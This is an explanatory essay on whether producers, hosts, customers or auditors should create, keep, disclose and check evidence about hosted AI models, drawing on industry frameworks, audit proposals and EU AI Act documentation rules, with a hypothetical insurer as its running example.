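# Whether producers or customers should hold the evidence about hosted AI models

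## The evidence, the parties and what it means to hold a record

A hosted AI model is one that a provider runs and an organisation uses over a network. The organisation's software sends text to the provider's application programming interface (API). The provider runs the text through the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, then returns an answer and charges for it. Most enterprises use advanced models this way. They have to with closed models, because the companies that train them do not release the weights.

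An enterprise that relies on a hosted model may later have to show a regulator, a court or its own board where the model came from, what it could do, and that it was the model in use. Nearly all the evidence for this starts out with other companies. People disagree about whether it should stay there or customers should hold it themselves, partly because they use "hold" and "responsible" loosely.

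### From producer to customer

The producer trains the model, or modifies an existing one enough to be responsible for the result. The host runs it and answers requests. Sometimes an intermediary, such as a reseller or a router that picks among hosts, passes requests along. The customer is the enterprise that uses the answers and has no access to the weights. The producer also relies on suppliers of data and of earlier models, whom the customer never deals with.

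*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of hosted model services and divides a service into five layers: the supply of the model, the software that runs it, the interface that takes requests and meters usage, the application that assembles each prompt, and the use of the output. It treats the first three layers as controlled by a single "provider". In practice the producer and the host are often different companies, which matters a good deal for evidence.

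A producer knows the training data, the earlier versions and its own test results. If another company hosts the model, the producer may see none of the customer's traffic. The host sees every prompt and answer and knows which files its machines have loaded, but it did not observe the model's training. An intermediary knows which host it chose. The customer sees its own prompts, the answers, the delay, the model name and the bill. According to Zhou and colleagues, the customer can see what the host served and charged for only through the interface.

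A hypothetical European health insurer uses a closed model through a cloud platform to help assess 50,000 applications a year, or about 200 each working day. The model reads an applicant's medical history and drafts an assessment, and an underwriter decides. If the model behind the interface got worse and nobody noticed for a month, it would have drafted assessments for about 4,000 applications in that time.

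### Three kinds of evidence

Training lineage is the record of the earlier models, data and training steps that went into a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a demanding version: identifiers for each dataset, the training code, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of hardware, and the logs and times of the run, all bound to the exact model file the run produced.

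The insurer can get much less information about a closed model. OpenAI, for example, has published the summary of training content that EU law requires for GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the official form. AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, grades these summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* page gives this one a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that in its preliminary view need one and lack it. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most producers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used, and none names the websites it crawled itself.

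A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do under stated conditions. For example, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, averaged over three trials through Google's own API. The record of an evaluation includes its conditions because nobody can repeat the test without knowing the model version, the settings and how the model was accessed.

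Weight attestation is a signed statement that ties an identified set of weights to a claim. For example, since March 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC Catalog with a signature over the model's files, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Anyone who downloads such a model can confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA signed. The signature does not show which files a host has loaded today, which requires a further statement from the host or its hardware.

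Lineage is about where a model came from, evaluation is about what it can do, and attestation is about whether a given model is the one described. CoSAI sorts signed claims into similar groups: "provenance" claims about the process and inputs, "property" claims such as a test score, and "integrity" claims about the files.

None of the three can replace another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even exact knowledge of the training data is not enough to establish how a model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect its behaviour. An accurate test score does not help a customer who is getting a different model. When Zhang and colleagues put the MedQA questions to three unofficial resellers of "Gemini 2.5 Flash", accuracy fell to about 37%. And an enterprise could identify a model's weights exactly without knowing whether the model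 misreads blood tests.

There is a precise way to ask whether the service matches the contract. Zhou and colleagues require that, for every request x in the customer's workload,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

Here S(x) is the distribution of answers the service gives to x, M*(x) is the distribution the contracted model would give under its published settings, D is a measure of distance that the parties agree on, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. Because the condition applies to outputs rather than to the files that weight attestation checks, a service can meet one and fail the other. A host could load the right weights and still fail the condition by adding hidden instructions to each prompt. It could also load a lightly compressed copy of the weights, which would not match the attested files, and still meet the condition.

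### Hashes, signatures and claims

A cryptographic hash is a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, compares it to a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a file that matches a given hash or find two different files with the same hash. Changing even one of a model's hundreds of billions of weights changes the hash.

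A signer creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the signature shows who signed the data and that the data has not changed since, and it prevents the signer from later denying the signature.

Hashes and signatures work together for models. In CoSAI's recommended procedure, the producer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the check fails. The software is free and simple. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a single command that takes the model, the signature and the expected signer's identity.

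The insurer can't hash a hosted model because it doesn't have the file on its own disk. If the host sends it a hash that matches the one the producer published, that doesn't show which model the host is running, because the host could have copied the hash. Stronger evidence requires something like remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of what a protected machine has loaded, and the host has to offer it. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider and found none that customers can adopt without that provider's cooperation.

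Signatures also have a limit unrelated to hosting. They show only who made a claim and whether anyone has altered it. A laboratory can sign a wrong test score as easily as a right one, so CoSAI goes too far when it writes that after a valid signature "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation". CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust the signer less afterwards, which works only if somebody finds out that the claim is false. Blockchains do not help either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a blockchain record of provenance does not prove provenance.

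A claim becomes evidence that an outsider can check when the outsider can test it without relying on the claimant's word. The insurer can test many capabilities by running its own questions through the API. It would need the hardware report to check which weights are loaded. It has almost no way to check training lineage, because it can't observe a training run that ended months ago or repeat it.

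### Five acts behind one word

Calling a producer "responsible" for evidence may mean that it must create the record, keep it, disclose it, check it, or answer for any errors in it. Even the shared-responsibility frameworks that cloud companies use to divide duties can fail to distinguish between these duties.

A party can create a record of an event only if it was present. Only the producer can log a training run as it happens, and only the host can record which files it loaded at a given time. The insurer can log what it sent, what came back and under which model name.

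Anyone with a copy of a record can keep it. Holding evidence here means keeping a record in a form that the holder can produce later and show to be unaltered. A dated copy with a hash and the producer's signature meets that standard, but a link to the producer's web page does not, since the producer can edit the page. For models whose producers require human review, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to its *Data retention* page. An applicant whom the insurer turned down may well complain after a year, so the insurer needs its own log.

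Disclosure is the biggest risk for producers, because a full training record contains trade secrets and sometimes information that could expose them to legal claims. As a partial alternative, a producer could give the insurer a hash of the record. If they had a dispute three years later and the producer opened the record to an auditor, the auditor could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed the record since the hash was made. The insurer would hold evidence about the record without having read it, but the hash could not show that the record was accurate to begin with.

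Checking a record takes access and skill, and either the customer or an outside auditor can do it. Contracts and law determine who must answer for the record, which may be a company that did none of the other work. A vendor's wording can seem to assign more responsibility than it does. For example, when Microsoft announced Claude models on its Foundry platform, it named their producer, Anthropic, as "data processor and SLA provider". A service-level agreement (SLA) is typically a promise about uptime and response, and would not normally cover a mistaken evaluation result.

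Producers and customers disagree less once we separate creating, keeping and disclosing records. Only producers can create training records, and customers are right that a record under the producer's sole control may change or disappear before they need it. Those two points are compatible, but the two sides do want different things on disclosure.

### Four ways to reach a model

Who can create and check each record depends on how the enterprise gets its answers.

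| Arrangement | Who runs the weights | Who handles the customer's prompts | Who could hash the loaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's own API | Producer | Producer | Producer |
| Cloud platform | Cloud company or producer, depending on the product | The company that runs the weights | The company that runs the weights |
| Resold or routed model | A host that the intermediary picks | Intermediary and host | Host |
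| Weights run by the customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A producer that offers a model through its own API trains, tests and serves the model itself. It could in principle link the records of all three steps without a gap, from the training run to the machine that answered a given request. But no independent company is involved in any of these steps, so nobody else is in a position to contradict the producer.

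When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the evidence about it can be split between two companies. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, its model service, Amazon Bedrock, runs a copy of the producer's software in accounts that the producer cannot enter, so the producer sees no logs, prompts or answers. This is attractive to an insurer with medical files, but it also means that the producer cannot vouch from its own knowledge for what Bedrock served on a given day, and AWS cannot vouch for the training. To connect their records, the insurer would need the same hash in the producer's evaluation report and in AWS's statement of what it loaded.

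The cloud company is not always the host, though. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* documentation describes a second product that customers also buy through an AWS account. Anthropic runs the models and processes the data for this product, while AWS handles login and billing. Foundry is similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, customers pay through Microsoft's Azure cloud and can have the model run there, but Anthropic operates it.

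Some buyers care a lot about this. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, "a big Dutch bank", does not allow that route. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but the bank's question of who hosts the model is the right one to ask first. The invented insurer's host is the cloud company, so the producer and host are separate firms.

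Customers know least about which model is answering when they buy through a reseller or a routing service. OpenRouter, which offers many models through one interface, by default picks a host for each request at random, with odds that depend on price, speed and reliability. Hosts of open-weight models may store the weights at different levels of precision, and the list of levels in OpenRouter's *Provider routing* documentation includes "unknown". Two identical requests can therefore reach hosts running the same model at different precisions. A careful customer can remove much of this uncertainty by using the settings to name the permitted hosts, switch off fallbacks and filter by precision.

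Resellers that do not document their route leave no such option. Zhang and colleagues found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of them, 15 of which were run by individuals who gave no clear information about their identity. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares patterns in the answers with those of the real model. A failed test suggests model substitution but does not prove it, and three services cannot represent the whole market. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing, leaving nobody to answer for the service they had provided.

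An enterprise that runs the weights itself becomes its own host. Zhou and colleagues describe private deployment, in an environment that the customer controls or audits, as common in finance, healthcare and government. A customer that has the files can check them against the producer's signature just before loading them, and can test exactly what it runs. This does not settle questions about the model's lineage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "What model is this?" and what changes a model has undergone since its release among the key questions about open-weight models. The enterprise also takes over the host's job of recording what it loaded and when. The insurer cannot use private deployment in this form if it wants a closed model whose producer keeps the weights.

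## Deciding which party should create, keep and answer for each record

People who write about evidence on hosted models take roughly four positions on who should hold it.

The producer could keep everything, since it trained the model and knows the most about it. Closed models mostly work this way now. The customer could instead keep its own evidence, because it chose the model and will have to defend the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), a checklist for auditing companies that buy AI services, comes closest to this view. Independent auditors could inspect producers' private records and publish conclusions that everyone else can use, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The parties could also divide the work, so that different companies create, keep, disclose, check and answer for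 different records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most detailed attempt at this.

Dividing the work has the best case, mainly because each of the other arrangements fails on something that the customer needs.

### Leaving the evidence with the producer

The producer has the best access to the facts, and anyone else's record of the training run is a copy of what the producer wrote down. Keeping the file in one place is also cheap and protects secrets, some commercial and others dangerous. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If a producer sent every customer its full red-team report, which describes how testers attacked the model and what worked, a thief would only have to break into the least careful customer's systems.

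The main objection to producers holding the evidence is that they want to sell their models. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about manufacturers that largely certify themselves. A producer could run ten tests and publish only the seven good results, which would give a flattering picture even though every published number was true.

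A defender of this arrangement could reply that false statements lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The producer could also give customers a hash of its records so that they can detect later tampering. But the hash would not reveal the three missing tests, because an incomplete record still matches its own hash.

### Letting customers keep their own

Customers usually take the blame when something goes wrong. In announcing its framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) cited Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost the case. If the hypothetical insurer turns down an applicant because its model misread a medical history, the applicant will complain to the insurer and probably won't know who trained the model.

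A customer can also create evidence that a producer can't. The insurer can test the model on its own application forms, with its own prompts, through the cloud platform it uses. The producer doesn't have the forms and may not see the platform's traffic.

The obvious objection is that the insurer can keep signed copies only of what the producer is willing to disclose. It would have nothing on the rest, which is likely to include what it most wants to know.

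Once customers have bought a model, they have a reason to overrate it. The manager who chose the vendor wants the tests to go well, and so does the team whose project depends on the model. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that a board committee or similar body oversees the customer's assessments, so that the people who manage the AI systems don't control the assessments too. This seems sensible for a large insurer, but a company with 30 employees may have nobody independent to do the overseeing.

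### Auditors and public bodies

An independent auditor has no model to sell and could in principle see the secrets without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, internal risk assessments and staff. They suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads confidential files and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The full report would go to the audited company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and everyone else would get a summary.

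They define four levels of assurance:

- At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At the next, they spend months gathering direct evidence, and check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys.
- At the third, they monitor the company continuously over several years.
- At the highest, they could catch even a well-funded attempt to deceive them.

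In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They recommended the lowest level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

According to a December 2025 survey of the field, most outside evaluators had only the access that any paying user gets. An auditor with that access knows little more about a model's training lineage than the insurer does.

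Payment is a harder problem, because auditors whom producers hire and pay have a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Their remedies include disclosing financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and, at the higher levels, payment from someone other than the company under audit. They also want an official body to supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. These proposals are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that they work for AI. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in the outcome too.

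A government agency could do the auditing itself. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and because they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. The first argument is more convincing, though a government could weaken it by paying specialists well enough.

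A public register is a more modest option. The Cloud Security Alliance already runs one, called STAR, where companies submit security assessments, and is planning an annex on catastrophic AI risks. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), pilot assessments and training for assessors are due in the first half of 2027 and public register entries in the second half.

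However, an audit doesn't settle who keeps the evidence. The auditor checks the producer's records and publishes a conclusion, but the records may well stay with the producer. If the insurer later needs the test results themselves, it may still have to ask the producer for them.

### A thousand tests or one audit

Cost is the strongest argument for sharing the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 customers each spend $20,000 on the same test of the same model, or $20 million in total. A single $2 million audit would cost them $2,000 each, which is 90% less. The audit would be cheaper than separate tests as long as more than 100 customers shared it.

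The invented price of $2 million for the audit is at least plausible. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. For $2 million, the customers together could expect several months of work with access to private records, which none of them could get alone for $20,000.

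The shared audit would still miss a good deal, including the insurer's forms, its prompts and its underwriters' habit of accepting drafts late on a Friday. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits of producers have to be combined with assessments of particular uses.

The proposal also excludes companies that only deploy other people's models. Since the insurer's host is a cloud company, an accurate audit of the producer could still not cover the machines that answer the insurer's requests.

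An audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. An audit at their second level would also not detect long-running concealment or an undisclosed training run.

The thousand separate tests are also less wasteful than they look, because each one checks the copy that a particular customer was getting on a particular day. Customers learn little more about the model from them than from a single test, but an audit of the producer would have found none of the suspected substitutions that Zhang and colleagues detected at unofficial resellers.

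A combination costs much less than complete duplication. If the 1,000 customers share the $2 million audit and each spends another $5,000 on a short test of its own use, the total is $7 million, 65% below the original $20 million. The tests also cover the customers' own forms and endpoints, which the audit alone does not. But someone has to organise the cost-sharing, because each customer would prefer to let the other 999 pay for the audit and then read the summary. This is one reason producers so often end up paying.

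### When the model or the company is gone

Suppose an applicant sues the insurer three years after a decision. By then the host has retired the model, so the insurer can no longer test it and can use only the evidence that somebody kept.

If the producer holds the records, that depends on whether the producer still exists and still has the file. It may have had no duty to keep the file that long, and if it has gone bankrupt, the insurer may be dealing with an administrator who knows nothing about the model. Customer custody is much more reliable here because the insurer has its own copies, even if other companies fail. But those copies contain only what the producer disclosed. An auditor's file might contain more, but auditors can fail too, as Arthur Andersen did soon after its client Enron.

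The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) ask auditors to check that a producer has recorded hashes for every version in a model's release history and backs them up. Backups protect against a lost disk but not against the company closing. The producer would do better to deposit an encrypted copy of the full record with an outside custodian and give customers its hash. A court or an auditor could open the copy if necessary. At little cost, this would keep the record secret and preserve it if the producer closed. Software buyers have long used similar deposits, called escrow, for source code.

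### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its framework on 26 May 2026. Its main rule is that each component of an AI system should have exactly one accountable party. The framework sorts the components into five layers:

- **Business and usage:** the customer's policies, its legal duties and the training of its staff.
- **Information:** the data that goes into the system, and who may see it.
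- **Application:** the software built around the model.
- **Platform:** the machines and services that run the model.
- **Model provider:** the model itself, including its training data, testing and documentation.

The framework illustrates this with a chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. The model's producer is accountable for how susceptible the model was and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart, the application's developer for the safeguards that should have blocked the request, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding what data it could reach. Each company then has its own part to answer for, which should make it harder for the four to blame one another.

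The framework also lists the evidence each party should be able to show. For the model layer, this is model cards (which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results), training-data documents, red-team reports and SLSA attestations. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for signed statements about how software was built. A separate list of the minimum to demand from a model provider adds bias evaluations and an inventory of software components, but leaves out the build attestations. A customer that asked only for the minimum would therefore get documents about training and testing, but nothing that tied them to a particular set of weights.

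The platform layer has a similar gap. The framework makes whoever serves the model responsible for its integrity when it is loaded and while it runs. It lists security audit reports, safety filter settings and a model registry, which is a catalogue of model versions, as evidence. The registry is the most relevant of these, but it would not show which weights answered the insurer on a given day. The framework's appendix on evidence doesn't set a period for keeping any of these records, and refers readers to a companion workbook for detailed requirements.

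How much of the model layer falls to the customer depends on what it buys.

| What the customer buys | Examples in the framework | Customer's share of the model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Managed application | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot | "N/A" |
| Managed platform | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI | "Model evaluation" |
| Platform for AI agents | LangChain Enterprise, CrewAI Enterprise | "Shared" |
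| Rented machines | Models that the customer runs on Amazon EC2 | "Customer-owned" |

The insurer uses a managed platform, so it has to evaluate the model, and a more detailed version of the table adds choosing the vendor. If it bought a finished underwriting assistant instead, its share would drop to "N/A", which the framework defines to mean that the layer does not apply. That assigns the customer too little responsibility. The same model could be reading the same medical histories in both cases, and the insurer would have just as much to explain if the model misread them. The framework partly makes up for this by advising customers to ask the seller of a managed application for all the evidence that applies to the underlying models and platforms, but a customer that reads only the "N/A" might not ask.

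The framework's own tables also make the rule of one accountable party hard to follow. The summary of evidence lists two kinds of company as the accountable party for three of the five layers. This may be consistent with the rule, because each layer has many components, but the summary doesn't show which company answers for which document. Another table lists the producer as "accountable" for a model's auditability and the application's developer as "responsible" for it. In the framework's charting method, the responsible party does the work. The insurer built its own application, so read literally, the table requires it to make a model auditable when it can't see the model's records.

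If a party fails to meet its responsibilities, the CoSAI framework leaves penalties, liability and repairs to law and contracts, and advises organisations to cover them in their agreements with vendors. This is a fair limit for an industry group with no power to punish anyone. But the insurer gains little by citing the framework to a producer that refuses to hand over its red-team results, unless the contract already requires the producer to share them.

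The people who wrote the CoSAI framework come largely from companies that sell technology. Bill Stout, Doyin Awofodu and Christopher Lawson are the lead authors, and the other contributors include staff of Cisco, Intel and Meta. Reviewers came from Anthropic, Cisco, Dell and Meta, among others, and the committee that oversees CoSAI's technical work has co-chairs from Anthropic and IBM. The document lists no one as working for a bank, hospital or insurer, although it gives no employer for several people. The framework gives producers a long list of duties, but a group of customers would probably also have asked for retention periods and a right to see the evidence.

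### What the Cloud Security Alliance asks of each side

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security controls for cloud services, takes a more procedural approach. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It has separate guidance for five roles: model provider, cloud provider, application provider, customer, and a service provider that combines several components. A single control often assigns one part of a task to the producer and the other to the customer.

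Model documentation, for example, depends on both parties. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the producer writes model cards, formally approves them and keeps them accurate as the model changes. It also tells auditors to check that the customer asks for the cards, uses them to assess its risks and keeps them for its own records.

Responsibility for audits is also split. Producers should have their training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems independently assessed at least once a year. Auditors should confirm that customers "do not solely rely on provider audits" and that they commission assessments of their own use. Customers should also demand certifications or third-party assessments "rather than self-attestation", and a log of each change to the model and the reason for it. Under the matrix, service contracts should include a right to audit. A large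 bank may be able to get this right from an AI company, but a small customer that accepts standard terms probably can't.

Some of the customer guidance doesn't fit hosted models. Producers should sign every version of a model and pass on the hashes, and customers should check the hashes and signatures at least once a year and after every update. But the insurer never receives the files, so it can't check them itself and would have to ask the host for proof. The matrix doesn't cover what to do if the host refuses.

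At Level 1 of the STAR programme, a company uses the matrix to assess itself by answering 320 questions. At Level 2, a third party audits the company against the matrix. The standard format makes Level 1 entries easier to compare, but each is still the producer's own account.

Bregkou also compares the matrix with the EU's AI Act and finds that 85 of the 247 controls have no counterpart in the Act. This count measures how much the matrix adds to the Act, but not how many of the Act's duties a company could miss while satisfying every control.

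### Reports in the style of SOC 2

Wickey Wang, in Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, thinks dividing responsibility is not enough unless each party can prove it did its part. Wang's model is the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, which cloud companies give to their business customers. In it, an independent accountant reports on whether a company's controls are well designed and work. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether a system processes data correctly. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over several months, while a "Type I" report covers a single date.

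Wang wants AI producers to provide the equivalent of a SOC 2 Type II report on how they develop and deploy models. The companies that build products on those models, the enterprises that use them and the teams that install them would each document their own controls. Wang treats the installers separately from the enterprise because installers make many consequential decisions, often quickly and without a security review.

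This would suit the insurer in some ways. One report could serve every customer, which would avoid most of the duplicated cost. Companies give SOC 2 reports only to specified readers who know enough to understand them, so producers could include details they wouldn't publish. The insurer's own auditors already know how to read such a report.

A SOC-style report, however, mainly covers process. The insurer could learn from it that the producer requires two approvals before anyone replaces a model, and that the producer followed this rule from January to June. The insurer would still need evaluation results to learn how often the model misreads a blood test.

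Accountants also worry about the quality of existing SOC reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, software vendors now promise reports within weeks or even hours, which pressures accounting firms to do less work for lower fees. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports of one kind are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The vendors reply that their tools make the reports cheaper and more widely available. The accountants quoted compete with the high-volume firms, so they aren't neutral, but a customer can check their complaint by comparing two reports from the same firm.

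If the standard form of assurance for cloud software has this problem after 15 years, a new version for AI would probably have it too, perhaps sooner. There are far fewer producers of advanced models than cloud companies, so losing one as a client would hurt an auditor more. The Journal of Accountancy advises buyers to check the accounting firm's size, qualifications and peer reviews, and to ask how it chose its samples, advice that would apply to AI with little change.

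### Where the positions agree

The conflicts are over who gets to see the producer's records and who pays to check them. Nobody proposes that customers write the training record, or that producers answer for how an insurer uses a draft assessment. The most workable answer on access is for customers to keep copies of everything they are allowed to see, while an auditor inspects the rest and an outside custodian stores it. On the cost of checking, a shared audit combined with short tests by each customer is better than either one alone, provided that someone other than the producer chooses the auditor.

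In the table, "agreed" means that all four positions lead to much the same answer. Even where the same party is answerable for a record under all four, the penalty is left to contracts and the law.

| Act | Training lineage | Capability evaluation | Weight attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Agreed: the producer | Disputed: the producer alone, or auditors and customers as well | Agreed: the producer signs the weights and the host states what it loaded |
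| Keep | Disputed: the producer alone, or a sealed copy elsewhere too | Disputed: the producer alone, or dated copies with customers too | Mostly agreed: hashes and signatures reveal no secrets, so anyone can keep them |
| Disclose | Disputed: a public summary only, or the full record to an auditor | Agreed for main results; disputed for details that could help an attacker | Agreed for the producer's signatures; unsettled for the host's loading records |
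| Check | Agreed that customers can't; disputed whether an auditor should | Disputed: one shared audit, or tests by each customer | Unsettled: customers can check only if the host offers proof |
| Answer for errors | Agreed: the producer | Agreed: the producer for its results, the customer for how it relies on them | Agreed: the producer for its signature, the host for what it loads |

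## Finding what the law already requires producers and customers to keep

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, partly settles who keeps evidence about AI models and who sees it. It requires producers of general-purpose models to document them, with different documents for different readers. American rules require much less.

The Act calls the producer of a model its "provider". A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model is a "downstream provider", and a company that uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer". The hypothetical insurer is both a downstream provider and a deployer, because it built its underwriting application around a hosted model and uses that application itself.

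### Who gets which documents

Producers have four duties under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments. They must write technical documentation, which the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) and national authorities can request. They must give downstream providers a second set of documents that lets them understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the training content, the only one of the four items that the Act makes public.

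*Annex XII*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the Act, lists the minimum contents of the second set. The list includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters (weights), the formats it accepts, its licence, and the type, provenance and curation of its data, but it doesn't include test results.

Annex XI, the list for authorities, adds the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, how the producer obtained and selected the data, checks for bias, and the computing power and energy used. Producers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also document their evaluation results and any adversarial testing.

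The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns both lists into a single form. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani chaired the group that wrote its Transparency Chapter. For each item, the form shows who should receive it:

| Item | Downstream provider | AI Office | National authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions and release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier marketed models that the producer modified to make it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
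| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash or a service's address | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Range | Two significant figures | Range |
| Stages of training and reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data and broad categories of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the producer obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | No | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
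| Subject areas, regions and languages of the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and processing of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Evaluation results | No field | No field | No field |

The insurer therefore learns little about the model's lineage. The form has boxes for web crawling and private datasets, so the insurer learns that the producer crawled the web and bought datasets, but not whether the data included much medical text or how the producer looked for bias. The field for earlier models covers only those "previously placed on the market", so a producer that started from an unreleased internal model could apparently write "N/A".

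Downstream providers don't receive the authenticity evidence either, although it is the only item on the form that could tie the documents to particular weights. They wouldn't gain much from it with a hosted model, because for hosted models the form accepts the service's web address as evidence, and a producer can change the weights without changing the address.

The missing field for evaluation results is the strangest gap, since Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". For models with systemic risk, the Code covers evaluation in a separate chapter on safety and security. A downstream provider that wants test results has to ask for them.

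### Ten years and fourteen days

Signatories of the Code must keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market. If the producer of the insurer's model released it in March 2026, the producer would have to keep those versions until March 2036. If an applicant whom the insurer turned down in 2028 sued in 2031, the producer should still have the documentation from 2028.

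The insurer may not be able to get it, though. The Code entitles downstream providers to the information in "the most up-to-date" documentation but doesn't mention a right to older versions. The insurer should save a dated copy whenever the producer issues an update, which takes little effort.

Signatories must also protect the documentation from "unintended alterations". Read literally, this covers accidents but not a producer deliberately rewriting an embarrassing page. The Code encourages producers to follow established technical standards for their records but doesn't require them to give anyone a hash of those records.

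Downstream providers can ask for more than the form contains. Signatories must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Such a request is the insurer's best legal route to evaluation results. It could ask, for example, how the dated model version it uses scored on the producer's medical tests, and under what settings.

The downstream provider must need the requested information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations "and" to comply with the Act. A producer that wants to refuse could argue that both conditions must hold, and that an insurer with few duties under the Act before December 2027 doesn't meet the second. That seems a poor reading, because the duty to inform downstream providers already applies. Still, the insurer would make refusal harder by naming the decision that depends on each item.

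The Code is voluntary. Producers may rely on it to show they comply with Article 53, but those that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A customer should check that its producer signed the Transparency Chapter before relying on the Code's 10-year or 14-day periods.

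### Trade secrets and open models

Producers can withhold some of what a downstream provider asks for, because Article 53 makes their duty to inform downstream providers subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The article has no rule for cases where a customer needs a producer's secret to understand a limitation. A list of purchased datasets is plausibly a trade secret. The error rate on a public medical test is less plausibly one, so the insurer has a better case for requesting test results than training records.

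The Code also requires anyone who receives the documents to respect the producer's secrets and protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. The insurer therefore couldn't simply attach the documents to a letter to a disappointed applicant. It should settle in advance whether it may show them to its auditor, its supervisor or a court.

Producers are exempt from both documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence if they also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Models with systemic risk aren't exempt, and producers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption presumably exists because anyone can inspect an open model, but having the weights doesn't settle questions about lineage. An insurer that switched to a smaller open model could therefore have a weaker legal claim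 to know where its model came from.

### Companies that only use a system

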